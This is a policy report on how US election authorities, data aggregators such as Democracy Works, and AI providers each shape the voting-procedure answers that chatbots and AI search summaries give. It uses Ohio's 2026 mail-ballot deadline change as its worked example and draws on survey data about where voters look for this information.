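# How election authorities and AI providers should divide responsibility for voter information

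## Who sets the rules of voting, and how do they reach an AI assistant's answer?

Procedural voting information is what a person needs to know to vote: whether they are eligible, how and by when to register, where and on what dates to vote, what identification to bring, how to return a ballot and how to fix a mistake on one. Some voters now put these questions to an assistant, which is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or an AI summary at the top of a search page that answers in its own words. The provider, the company that offers the assistant, controls how it produces its answers but has no power over the voting rules. An election authority decides whether a ballot counts. It is a public body that runs elections or issues binding instructions on them, such as a state election office or a county clerk.

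Procedural information differs from most of what people ask about elections because a public body has fixed the answer in advance. A registration deadline, for example, is set for a given place, election and type of voter, and somebody has the job of publishing it. Whether a candidate would make a good governor is a matter of judgement, and whether fraud changed an old result is a dispute for courts and investigators to settle. Results do not exist until the polls close, and they stay provisional until officials certify them. The list of candidates on the ballot is only partly procedural, since an election office certifies it but people who ask about it soon ask about the candidates themselves.

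### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the right answer to a voting question depends heavily on where the voter lives. Congress has set a common day for federal elections and some national requirements, but state legislatures write most of the rules. Courts can block or revive a rule. State election offices, usually under a secretary of state, turn the law into instructions and forms. Roughly 10,000 local jurisdictions, mostly counties but in some states cities and townships, then mail ballots, open polling places and count votes.

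Informing voters is part of the same job, but it is often poorly funded. Merivaki and Suttmann-Lea (2024), in *Voter Education Report*, interviewed officials from seven state election offices. The Kentucky official said their office had the least funding of any in the state's executive branch and lacked the money or staff to formally evaluate its outreach. Still, these offices administer the deadlines they publish, which nobody else does, so a change should appear on their websites first. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how two assistants handle voters' questions, bases its case for state websites on this advantage.

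In Australia, by contrast, one body, the Australian Electoral Commission, runs federal elections throughout the country under one act of parliament, so a postal ballot faces the same deadline in Perth as in Sydney. A correct page on the commission's website is therefore correct for all voters, though a mistake on it would also reach them all. The states have their own commissions for state elections.

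American voting rules also change. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Mail Ballot Deadlines, 2014-2024* (2026) shows that 20 of 56 states and territories, counting the District of Columbia, changed their arrival deadline for mailed ballots at least once in that decade. Those 20 changed it twice on average. That count covers only one kind of rule. According to PBS News' *Many GOP states have imposed voting rules mirroring Trump's midterm proposals* (2026), nearly 40 laws took effect for the first time in the 2026 midterms.

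### One deadline, followed through Ohio

Evans (2025) reported in *Ohio lawmakers send new Election Day deadline for absentee ballots* that Ohio gave mailed ballots ten days after Election Day to arrive in 2022 and four days in 2024, and that the legislature voted in November 2025 to remove the grace period. Governor Mike DeWine signed the bill, SB 293, on December 19.

*S.B. 293 Final Analysis* (Wendel, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, explains how the ballot deadline changed. Under the old rule, a ballot counted if its postmark was no later than the eve of the election and it reached the board within four days after the polls closed. From March 20, 2026, a ballot must reach the county board of elections by 7:30 p.m. on Election Day, regardless of its postmark. Military and overseas voters keep the four extra days if they sign the envelope by the close of the polls.

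This legal change is relatively simple, but it can still be misstated. The Ohio General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill Number 293* amends fourteen sections of the state code, and the deadline is in one of them. The act also took effect three months after it was signed, so somebody asking in February about the May primary needed a rule that was not yet in force.

Courts make this harder because one court can reverse another's ruling. In October 2024, a federal appeals court held that Mississippi could not accept mail ballots that arrived after Election Day in federal elections. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that it could. According to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026), the Court reasoned that federal statutes require voters to choose on Election Day but set no deadline for receiving the ballots.

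The ruling left each state's own deadline for mailed ballots in place, though someone who saw only the headlines could conclude that ballots may now arrive late everywhere. Ingles (2026), in *Ohio mail-in ballots are unaffected by the US Supreme Court ruling*, reported the same day that Ohio's stricter rule would stay. DeWine had said he had no choice, because he expected the Court to rule against Mississippi. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that Congress could still choose a national solution (PBS News, *Supreme Court rules states can count late-arriving mailed ballots*, 2026).

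Official instructions follow the statute. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Directive 2026-02* (2026), dated January 15, gave county boards until February 12 to update their forms, envelopes and voter information, with extensions on request. A board that ran short of new return envelopes could cover the outdated text on old ones, provided the patch would not come off easily. Boards also had to accept older ballot request forms that still listed the former postmark deadline. This was fair to voters, but it meant that a valid official form could still show a wrong date in the spring.

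Old web pages are harder to correct. The Ohio Secretary of State's *2026 Ohio Elections Calendar* (2025), last updated in August 2025, was right when it came out. For the May 5 primary it gives a postmark deadline of May 4 and an arrival deadline of May 9, with matching dates for an August special election. Hamilton County, home to Cincinnati, posted a copy on its election website. With the state's form number, a citation to the code for each date and a government web address, the copy has every mark of an official source, meaning a document or data file published by the responsible election authority. A voter who trusted it and mailed a ballot on the last day it allowed would very probably not have had that ballot counted.

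Even a current official page can mislead a hasty reader. The Alaska Division of Elections' *States may count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day* (2026), a notice from the day of the Supreme Court ruling, gives Mississippi's five-day limit as an example but omits Alaska's own ten-day limit.

Hardly anyone outside government can follow fifty states' directives, let alone thousands of county pages. Much of the information therefore passes through aggregators, organisations that collect rules and locations from many election authorities and supply them in one format. Democracy Works' *What it Takes to Publish Accurate Election Information* (2026), a short account by one such organisation, describes staff who find, verify and interpret the rules. Aggregators can interpret the same rule differently.

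In February 2026 the Movement Advancement Project (2026), a think tank that compares state laws, listed Ohio among the states that require mail ballots to arrive by Election Day and Mississippi, with an asterisk, among those that accept them later. Its earlier list had the two states the other way round. Ohio moved because its legislature had changed the law. Mississippi had not changed its statute, so the compilers had probably changed their reading of a court case that was still open. Federal compilations can also contain errors. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's list of changes omits Ohio's 2024 cut in its grace period from ten days to four, though the Commission's main table shows it.

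### Memory, search and data feeds

So by the time a voter asks, several versions of the Ohio deadline are circulating, some of them official. The version the assistant gives depends a good deal on where it gets its answer.

One possibility is that the answer comes from training memory, which is what the underlying language model learned from its training text, up to some cutoff date. The model does not look anything up. It relies on patterns learned from many documents, which combine information from different years. This makes errors likely for Ohio, because the ten-day period applied in every general election from 2014 to 2022, the four-day period was short-lived, and the present rule is new. A model working from memory could easily state the ten-day rule confidently, and one whose training ended before SB 293 could get the current rule right only by luck. The update lag, the time between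 a change in a voting rule and when an assistant's answers reflect it, then lasts until the provider releases a newer model.

Retrieval means looking up outside documents or data at the moment of answering, most often by web search. The software sends a query, gets back a few pages and passes their text to the model, which writes an answer from them. This can cut the lag to days or hours. But the answer then depends on which pages are picked, and a search about Ohio ballots might return the January directive, the superseded calendar or a story about Mississippi. Sound reporting can also mislead. Ingles's article is right on its main point, but its last line attributes the rejection of late ballots in the May primary to postmarks after Election Day, even though postmarks no longer mattered by then.

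An election data feed removes the need for most of this reading. It is structured, regularly updated information that software can query directly. A query returns a date in a labelled field, tied to a particular place and election, instead of a page about voting in Ohio. Democracy Works offers a feed whose records show when they were last updated and whose place identifiers nearly all include the state. Another, documented in Google's *Elections*, takes a voter's address. If two elections fall on the same day for that address, it withholds polling places until the software specifies an election, which seems better than guessing. A feed can still be out of date or incomplete if the people who maintain it haven't updated it or have left out details.

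Voting information needs to identify the state because place names repeat across states. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, gave the example of someone in Harrison County, West Virginia, who asks a chatbot about voting in Harrison County without naming the state. Seven other states, including Mississippi, Indiana and Texas, also have a Harrison County.

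The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's figures for the 2024 general election show how a correct deadline for one state could be wrong for a voter in another. With a postmark no later than Election Day, November 5, a mailed ballot could arrive as late as November 12 in West Virginia or Mississippi. In Texas it had to arrive by November 6, and in Indiana by Election Day itself. Warner was describing a worry and did not cite a voter to whom this had happened, and an assistant that knows the user's location or asks for the state would avoid the error. Still, better source data alone would not help, since only the voter can supply the missing fact, which is the state where they vote.

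An answer can give the right county and date and still leave out what the voter needed, so States United separates accuracy from adequacy. In its early 2026 tests, it found no verifiable factual errors, but some answers correctly explained how to register without directing the voter to the state website where registration takes place. In Ohio, "your ballot must arrive by 7:30 p.m. on Election Day" is true for most people but wrong for a soldier overseas, who has four more days. It also omits that a voter already in line at a drop box at 7:30 may still deposit a ballot.

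Polling places are the extreme case, because the answer depends on a street address. States United argues that no AI platform can match an address to precinct maps in real time, so the only responsible course is to send the voter to the official lookup tool. This overstates the technical limits, since Google's feed does such lookups. But the argument holds for an assistant that isn't connected to such a feed, or whose user would rather not type in a home address.

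The last step depends on the voter and the Postal Service. Before the May primary, the elections director of Montgomery County, Ohio, stated the new rule bluntly, telling WYSO, "The postmark does not matter" (*May primary will be first Ohio election without grace period*, 2026). Even so, Marshall and Huntsman (2026) reported in *More than 1,500 mail-in ballots tossed in first election* that more than 1,500 mailed ballots were not counted. That figure does not measure how many voters were misinformed, since a ballot mailed in good time can still arrive late.

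USPS's *Election Mail and Political Mail Overview* advises voters to mail a ballot at least a week before it has to arrive. VoteAmerica's *Absentee and mail ballot deadlines* extends the same advice to states that go by the postmark, because the Postal Service does not guarantee a postmark on the day of mailing. An assistant that gave an Ohio voter only the exact deadline on the afternoon of May 4 would have been accurate but not very useful, because the voter also needed to know that the mail would probably be too slow and that they could still deliver the ballot by hand.

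## Where do voters get information on how, when and where to vote?

An Ohio voter in the spring of 2026 could have heard about the new ballot deadline from the county board, a search page, a relative or a chatbot. Surveys seldom ask separately where people get this kind of information. Most ask where people learn about elections in general, which groups polling hours with debates and candidates' positions, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

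### How the question changes the answer

In 2022 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked adults where they turn to learn about registering, voting and how elections are run. The top choices were state and local election officials and search engines. In December 2023 it asked 2,203 adults the broader question of where they would look for information about elections. Only 18% named their local or county election administrators, who ranked fifth behind news professionals, commentators, candidates and fact-checking organisations (*Who Voters Trust for Election Information in 2024*, 2024).

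The Center calls this a notable decline, but it also explains that it had changed the question. That change probably accounts for much of the gap, since someone can sensibly rely on the county clerk for a registration deadline and on television for campaign news. The 2022 question is the better guide to where people get procedural information, although some may name election officials because that sounds like the right answer, even if they have never visited the clerk's website.

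*State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a newer poll by AP-NORC, asked 1,036 adults where they generally go first to find out whether news about the midterms is true. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed them between July 29 and August 10, 2026. The most common answer was an internet search (37%), followed by national television (8%). AI chatbots got 4% and federal agencies 3%. None of the fifteen answers in the published results is a state or local election office.

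The most popular answer, "an internet search," does not identify who supplied the information, because the poll had no question about which source people found through their search. It could have been a county website, an aggregator, a news story or an AI summary that the person read without opening any of the results.

### Who has trouble finding it

Most people think information on how to vote is easy to find, but fewer think so than before. AP-NORC found that 63% of adults said it was easy to find factual information about how to register, down from 71% in the summer of 2024. The share who said the same about how to cast a ballot fell from 63% to 54%, and the share who said it was difficult rose from 13% to 20%.

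These drops are too large to be sampling noise, but they may not mean the information got worse. The 2024 election was presidential and got far more coverage. The share of adults who follow elections and politics very closely fell from 52% to 41% between the two polls, and people who pay less attention may feel less sure where to look. New voting laws are another plausible cause. The question also measures how easy people think it is to find information, not whether that information is accurate, so a voter who quickly found Ohio's superseded calendar would have called the search easy.

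Some voters need this information more than the averages suggest. First-time voters have no earlier election to go by. People who have moved may have the wrong polling place in mind even if they have voted for years, and in nearly every state they have to update their registration. Even a change of polling place can keep people from voting. Los Angeles County cut its number of polling places for California's 2003 recall election, so many voters had to go somewhere new. In *Turning Out to Vote*, Brady and McNulty (2011) found that turnout was about two percentage points lower among these voters than among similar voters who kept their old polling place. They attributed the difference partly to longer journeys and partly to the trouble of finding out where to go.

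Language is a further barrier. Federal law requires jurisdictions with enough citizens who have limited English to provide election materials in other languages, but it covers only Spanish and Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native languages. A citizen who reads mainly Arabic or Haitian Creole may find no official information in their language, while a chatbot will answer in either one. Chatbots could therefore be unusually useful to these voters, who could also be less able to check the answers against an official page.

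The polls can't show how often this happens. AP-NORC interviews people in English and Spanish, and the Pew Research Center, whose surveys supply most of the American figures on AI use, says its results for Asian adults represent only English speakers.

Election offices can also reach people who never ask for information. Before the 2016 election, Pennsylvania mailed postcards about registering to residents who appeared to be eligible but unregistered, leaving out a randomly chosen group for comparison. *The Power of the State* (Bryant, Hanmer and colleagues, 2022) found that the postcards raised both registration and turnout by about one percentage point. *Emails from Official Sources Can Increase Turnout* (Malhotra, Michelson and Valenzuela, 2012) found that reminder emails from a California county's registrar raised turnout slightly, although earlier experiments with emails from other groups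 had mostly found no gain.

An increase of one percentage point is small, but postcards are cheap, and mailing them to a million people would mean about 10,000 more voters. It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the information and how much from the reminder. Either way, an assistant that only answers questions could not replace such a mailing, because most of the people who benefited weren't looking for information.

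### Which officials people trust

Official information only helps voters who believe it, and trust in federal agencies now depends heavily on party. In AP-NORC polling, the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in federal agencies' information about the government rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The obvious explanation is that the White House changed hands in between.

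The poll's summary describes these as people with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but its detailed chart shows that the figures also include those who answered "a moderate amount". The share of Republicans who gave one of the two stronger answers rose only from 8% to 9%, while the share of Democrats fell from 30% to 12%. The Republican shift was mostly from distrust to moderate trust, and few people in either party now trust federal agencies strongly.

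Most Americans trust their local election officials. In May 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,537 adults for States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*. Of these, 65% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the local officials who administer elections, 67% in those who certify the results, and 54% in their state's secretary of state. Only 8 to 10% had no trust at all in their local officials, while 46% had none in the Trump administration.

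However, States United asked whether people trust officials to keep elections "free, fair, and secure", which is a different question from whether they believe the opening hours on a county website. A person could doubt the count and still accept the address of the polling place. The group's figures also don't closely match those of AP-NORC, which found that only 16% strongly trust information about the government from their state government and another 35% trust it moderately. But AP-NORC's question covers everything a state government might talk about, and its scale includes a middle option that draws cautious answers.

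Trust in state and local election administration also varies by race and ethnicity. According to PBS's *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*, 72% of white Americans think their state and local governments will run elections fairly, compared with 63% of Black Americans and 57% of Latinos, still a majority of each group. If an assistant has to name one authority for a voter to check with, the local or state office looks like a safer choice than a federal one, and it usually has the answer.

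### How many voters ask an assistant

The best American figure for deliberate chatbot use comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from October 12 to 18. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Most of these users wanted to know about candidates or check something they had heard. But 40% of the chatbot users asked about registration, polling locations or voting by mail, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the detailed results.

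Those two numbers imply that about 3% of adults, or roughly eight million people, had asked a chatbot a procedural question. The estimate is rough, since the 40% is based on 427 respondents and has a margin of error of nearly six points. It is probably low for the whole campaign, because the interviews ended two weeks before Election Day, when many people had not yet thought about where their polling place was.

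Questions about politics or government in general find much higher chatbot use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. AP-NORC asked how often people get information about the government from a chatbot, and 51% said never, down from 69% two years earlier, while about 11% said daily. Neither question is about voting, and citing either result as the share of voters who rely on AI for election information would overstate that share several times over.

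Pew's narrower question could also miss some people. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, found that seeking information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of what users did in exchanges on political subjects, which included taxes, courts and state services. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a registration form might think of it as paperwork and not report it as looking for election information.

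Stated intentions are weaker evidence than reported use. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, and 62% said the same of Google Search. The question did not cover voting procedure. Pew's October figure of 8% covers all kinds of election information, so some people who planned to use a chatbot may not have done so, but the two polls' samples and questions differ too much to be sure.

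*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of how people in Britain behaved around the 2024 general election. The AI Security Institute, the government body behind the study, reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, used chatbots to find information relevant to their electoral choice. This is higher than the American figure from two years later, when chatbots were more widespread, but the British question covered any information relevant to that choice, which could include reading up on immigration or taxes. The figure therefore reveals little about how many people asked about voting procedure. British voters have less to ask about procedure because each registered voter receives a poll card before the election with the date and the address of the polling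 station.

Many more people encounter AI in an ordinary search than go to a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in an August 2026 Pew survey said they see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew asked in February 2026 whether people read the summaries, 60% said they do and another 10% weren't sure.

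None of these surveys measured how many people read an AI summary about how to vote. That number depends on how often search engines show a summary for such questions, which providers can change at any time. But more people start with a search engine than with any other source when they check election news, and most adults read the summaries. If only one adult in ten had looked up a voting rule and read the summary above the results, that group would be about three times as large as the one that asked a chatbot. It would also include people who never decided to use AI and might not remember using it.

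Younger adults use chatbots most. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In October, 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults used them for election information. Young adults are also more likely to be voting for the first time or to have moved recently, so people who ask assistants probably need more procedural help than average. In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters of colour expected to use a chatbot, compared with 12% of white voters. Black and Latino Americans also have less confidence in state and local election administration, though no survey here links this to chatbot use.

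### What people do with the answer

Few people who use chatbots seem to trust them completely. In AP-NORC's poll, 7% strongly trusted information about the government from a chatbot, the lowest share of fifteen sources. Distrust would do little harm if people checked the answers, but 42% said it was difficult to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and only 20% said it was easy.

Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it with Pew. When a results page had an AI summary, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

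This was not an experiment, so the summaries may not be the reason for the low click rate. Google may show them mostly for questions that a sentence or two can answer, which would get fewer clicks anyway. The searches also covered every subject, and clicks may well be higher when people need a registration form, since they have to open a page to get it. But a summary seems to fully answer a question about a deadline or a polling place's opening hours, and there is little reason to expect voters to click more than other people in those cases. A link to the county website under a wrong date would then protect only the few who follow it, which would limit how much a provider can rely on links.

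The British study also tested whether people who use chatbots end up worse informed than people who search for themselves. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,858 people in the UK and recorded how strongly they believed a set of true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. Participants then researched two of these topics using either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards they believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, and the chatbot worked as well as the search engine.

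That is decent evidence that chatbots don't generally mislead people about politics, but it applies only partly to voting procedure. Assistants could do well on vaccine safety, which is widely written about and has the same answer in every county, and still make errors on ballot deadlines like Ohio's, which get less coverage and vary from place to place. The participants had also set out to research a topic, whereas a voter may read one sentence and then mail the ballot.

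## What do AI providers do now when someone asks how to vote?

When someone asks how to vote, AI providers design their assistants to respond in one of four ways: decline to answer, refer the voter to another site, answer from a web search, or answer from an election data feed. Most of the big products combine these approaches, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all changed or planned to change which ones they use, or how much they use each, during the 2026 campaign.

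### The four designs

Suppose an Ohio voter asks when a mailed ballot has to arrive. An assistant that declines to answer typically runs the message through a filter that detects election questions. If the filter catches it, the voter sees a stock reply instead of one written by the language model. The stock reply can't give the voter a wrong date, but the voter has to look elsewhere for the right one, and some people won't bother.

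Referral begins with the same check, but the software offers the voter a link or a banner for an official source or a voter service. The link can replace the answer or appear alongside it. When both appear, the voter may see a reliable website and, just below it, a 2022 deadline from the model's training data. Since few people click on links that accompany an AI answer, most would probably rely on that deadline.

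AI models that can search the web sometimes answer from their training data instead. In tests for Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two of the company's models searched for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Answers usually come with links, but the sources vary a lot between products. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. On ordinary voting questions, government sites made up 95% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, although these were the two most accurate models.

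An assistant connected to a data feed sends the feed the voter's state or address and gets back the deadline or polling place. The assistant can display this information unchanged or have the model write a reply from it. The model's reply reads better and can handle follow-up questions, but even when the feed is correct, the model might leave out an exception for soldiers overseas or change "received by" to "mailed by".

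### Google's change of course

Google used to decline to answer. In December 2023 it announced that Gemini, its chatbot, would restrict its answers to election questions. Gemini often offered a link to Google Search instead. Before the 2024 election, Google applied similar restrictions to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search pages, and to several smaller AI products. It said that people depend on it for current voting information and that generative AI could still make mistakes, for instance when the news was changing.

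At the same time, Google was adding a feature to its ordinary search with voter registration details that Democracy Works had compiled from state election offices. So the company already had good data in 2024 but did not give it to its language models. That was defensible when the models made more mistakes, but voters who preferred a chatbot had to take an extra step.

Google lifted its restrictions on AI answers to election questions in some products but not others. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports a quick test in June. Gemini and AI Mode (Google's conversational version of search) answered election questions, but the default search page still left out AI content.

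On September 9, eight weeks before Election Day, Google announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) that it was adding polling locations, registration deadlines and other data from state and local governments and Democracy Works to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. The app seems to have been the last to get the data. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), published the same day, describes the data as available in Search and coming to the app "soon". Neither organization gave a date for the app.

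This is a large change from 2024, but it isn't a promise of deference, which would mean letting the responsible official source settle the answer when sources disagree. On its elections page, *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google promises to prioritise authoritative information and link to official resources. It adds that its AI features sometimes draw on several sources, but doesn't explain there what happens if a popular news story gives a different deadline from the official one.

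### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT sent people with questions about the U.S. election to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, according to Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov*.

OpenAI moved most of the way to a data feed for 2026. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it first promised a Democracy Works integration for the autumn. On October 20 it announced that the integration was live in the United States and that ChatGPT now showed registration rules, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. Replies also include links to official election sources, and OpenAI states that "Election officials remain the authority on voting rules and certified results." OpenAI acknowledges who decides more clearly than Google does, but neither company's statement covers what the software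 does when the feed and a web page conflict.

The feed may have gone live some days before the announcement, but it still came late in the campaign. By October 20, registration had closed in Ohio and Texas, and people in many states were already voting. A voter who asked ChatGPT in September how to register got whatever the model and its web search produced.

Anthropic began the year with a banner on Claude.ai that directs people who ask about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot to TurboVote, Democracy Works' website for voters. Claude also writes its own answer, often using a web search. Bernard notes that the sample banner warned users that the model's information might be out of date. The warning is honest, but voters who heed it have to distrust the answer they asked for.

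In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would provide state-specific voting details from Democracy Works, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that answers on polling places and identification would arrive later that month, at most two and a half weeks before the election.

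A feed that arrives in late October is too late for most people who needed to register, but it can still help the many who ask on Election Day where to vote. Interest peaks at the end of the campaign. Anthropic told reporters in October that about 0.51% of a sample of consumer conversations involved elections or voting. On Election Day, the share was more than 5% of U.S. conversations on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The two samples may not cover the same countries, so the increase might be smaller than tenfold.

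### Companies with no published plan

In June, Bernard found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only major platforms that had issued a statement about generative AI in that year's elections. Most of the evidence on how the other companies' assistants handle voting questions comes from general documents and outside tests.

Meta's election policy covers its social networks, but not what its assistant, Meta AI, should tell voters. According to Meta (2026), the company puts notices linking to state and local voting information at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. It also sends Facebook users who search for election terms to state websites, and lets election officials send Voting Alerts to people in their area. Meta removes users' posts with inaccurate information about when, where and how to vote, but it hasn't published an equivalent standard for Meta AI. In the Institute's June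 test, the assistant twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Members of Congress overlooked this gap too. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), House members complained that Meta's 2026 policies "focus largely on paid political advertising". They asked the company nine questions, on subjects such as deepfakes, fake accounts and whether election officials have a way to report misleading posts, but none about the answers Meta AI gives to voters.

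xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, adopted referral in August 2024 under pressure from five state officials who had complained about wrong election information. The Minnesota Secretary of State announced that people who used election-related terms would be directed to Vote.gov, a federal website. By June 2026, Bernard could find no clear elections policy from xAI. Grok does still seem to refer people often. When de la Fuente and colleagues put misleading claims about elections to the model, it pointed to reliable sources in more than 90% of its replies. But without a published policy, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company requires this or whether it will survive the next model.

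Microsoft made election commitments before 2024 but, as far as Bernard could find, had not updated them for 2026. Its general description of Copilot suggests how it probably handles a voting question. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot filters the message for harmful content, decides whether it needs information from the web, chooses a model, and bases the reply on high-ranking search results, with links below. A high-ranking source doesn't necessarily have authority over the election. County pages often rank well, but a news story or an old calendar might too.

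Developers' policies matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs the model decides whether it can search the web and whether the voter sees a link, so the developer can't add a banner to every copy. Meta's Llama licence prohibits creating or promoting disinformation but doesn't require anyone to give voters current dates. Bernard notes that Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models with open weights, has election-specific policies and some safeguards.

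Bernard found that the other major platforms had issued no statement, which would include DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The lack of a plan matters because DeepSeek's V4 Pro model can give voters outdated information. Even with web search enabled, it referred to 2024 election dates 15 times in the Institute's test, and 36 of its answers treated the current election cycle as 2025.

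### How Democracy Works gets its data

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all turned to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that aggregates voting information and provides it in three main forms. TurboVote helps voters register, check their registration and find out how to vote. The Elections API is a paid data feed of election dates, rules and deadlines that other companies' software can query. Through the Voting Information Project, the nonprofit works with state and local offices to collect the locations of polling places, early voting sites and ballot drop-off points. Google uses this location data in its own products and offers it free to other developers through its Civic Information API.

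Democracy Works' *Our Research* explains how the organisation builds its election records. Before each year starts, staff list the elections they know about in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. At that stage a record may contain little more than a name and a date. Staff match each election to a geographic code that shows who is eligible to vote in it, and use census figures to decide whether the place is large enough to research in depth.

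Most of the detailed research happens closer to the election. Staff begin with the websites of state and local election offices. If a page is missing or unclear, they email or phone the officials. When officials are slow to reply, according to Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data*, staff work out some dates and rules from state and local law, and they may consult the minutes of council meetings for small local matters.

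This is sensible, but staff who calculate a date from a statute can get it wrong by misreading the statute. For example, they could read Ohio's new ballot deadline correctly but overlook the date it took effect.

Democracy Works staff compare several government sources where they exist, then do two rounds of quality checks. State election offices review the records for statewide and federal elections. Democracy Works doesn't describe a similar official review for city or school board elections, where accuracy depends more on the staff's own checks. *Transforming Election Data into Actionable Voting Guidance* says that people research, write and review all of Democracy Works' guidance without generative AI.

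These are better checks than most websites about voting can offer, and they would probably catch an outdated calendar like the one on Hamilton County's site. But Democracy Works' account of the process includes no measure of how well they work, such as an error rate or the usual time between a rule change and a corrected record. According to Democracy Works' *Protecting Voters in the Era of Generative AI*, every reply from the feed includes a link to a page where voters can review the source and report an issue.

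### What it asks developers to do

A company that buys the feed still has to decide how its assistant will use it. Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* recommends asking for the user's state before answering almost any election question. That would prevent the Harrison County mix-up that West Virginia's secretary of state worried about. If a developer can't connect to the feed yet, Democracy Works recommends linking directly to TurboVote.

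Democracy Works also advises developers to query the feed live and not to cache replies for long. Caching, which means storing a reply and reusing it later, is faster and cheaper. A day-old copy would be harmless for most of the year, but it could lead someone to miss their chance to vote on the day a court extends polling hours. Democracy Works warns against "extended periods" without giving a number of hours, so each developer has to choose a limit.

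Replies should link to the state's election website and acknowledge the state office as the most up-to-date source. Developers should also test that the links work and that the model hasn't made them up. An assistant should mention that exceptions exist even when it can't list them all. In the guidance's example, some chatbots say people must be 18 to vote, although some states let 17-year-olds vote in certain elections.

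The hardest advice to follow from Democracy Works is that developers shouldn't let the model paraphrase or summarise what comes from the feed, because that could change the meaning. Democracy Works also discourages showing raw data without context, unless the data directly answers the question. A product could satisfy both by displaying the official deadline word for word in a box and having the model write a short introduction. Google's mention of "interactive tools" suggests something like this. OpenAI has said its integration shows information directly in ChatGPT, which could mean a box or ordinary model text.

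Working in several languages makes this harder. OpenAI's integration works "across languages", but an English deadline has to be translated before a Spanish speaker can use it, and in a chatbot the model probably does the translating. De la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translation into Spanish sometimes confused voting locations with county election offices. TurboVote now has guidance in more than 20 languages, so some of the translation could come from people who know the subject. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which approach it uses.

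Democracy Works sells access to the feed it tells developers to use, which is a reason not to treat this guidance as a neutral standard. A fellow who was there in 2023 and 2024 wrote the guidance, and its claim that AI tools can't process data in real time is out of date now that assistants routinely search the web. Its advice on states, caching and links is still sound. Democracy Works' *Reports* lists a newer manual, *A Practical Guide to Using Election Information in AI Tools*, released in 2026.

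### Small towns, primaries and a single supplier

Democracy Works covers elections "serving communities of more than 5,000 people". Elsewhere it gives the usual threshold as 5,000 voters, which would also exclude somewhat larger places. About three quarters of incorporated U.S. cities and towns have fewer than 5,000 residents, though only a small part of the population lives in them.

Someone in a village of 900 people should still get correct dates for a governor's race, because that election is statewide. The gap is in records for village council elections and small school district votes. Web search is a weak substitute for those records, since these elections get little news coverage and the only notice may be a scanned document on the township's website. An assistant that can't find a record would do better to give the voter the clerk's phone number than to guess from the state's general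 rules.

The timing of these partnerships leaves a wider gap. De la Fuente and colleagues note that providers tend to arrange them ahead of major national elections, which does little for primaries and local elections in other years. Google's and OpenAI's 2026 integrations both came after Ohio's May primary, the first election under the state's new ballot deadline. Bernard notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election hub with Democracy Works data in November 2024, but that it was no longer active in June 2026, in the middle of the primaries.

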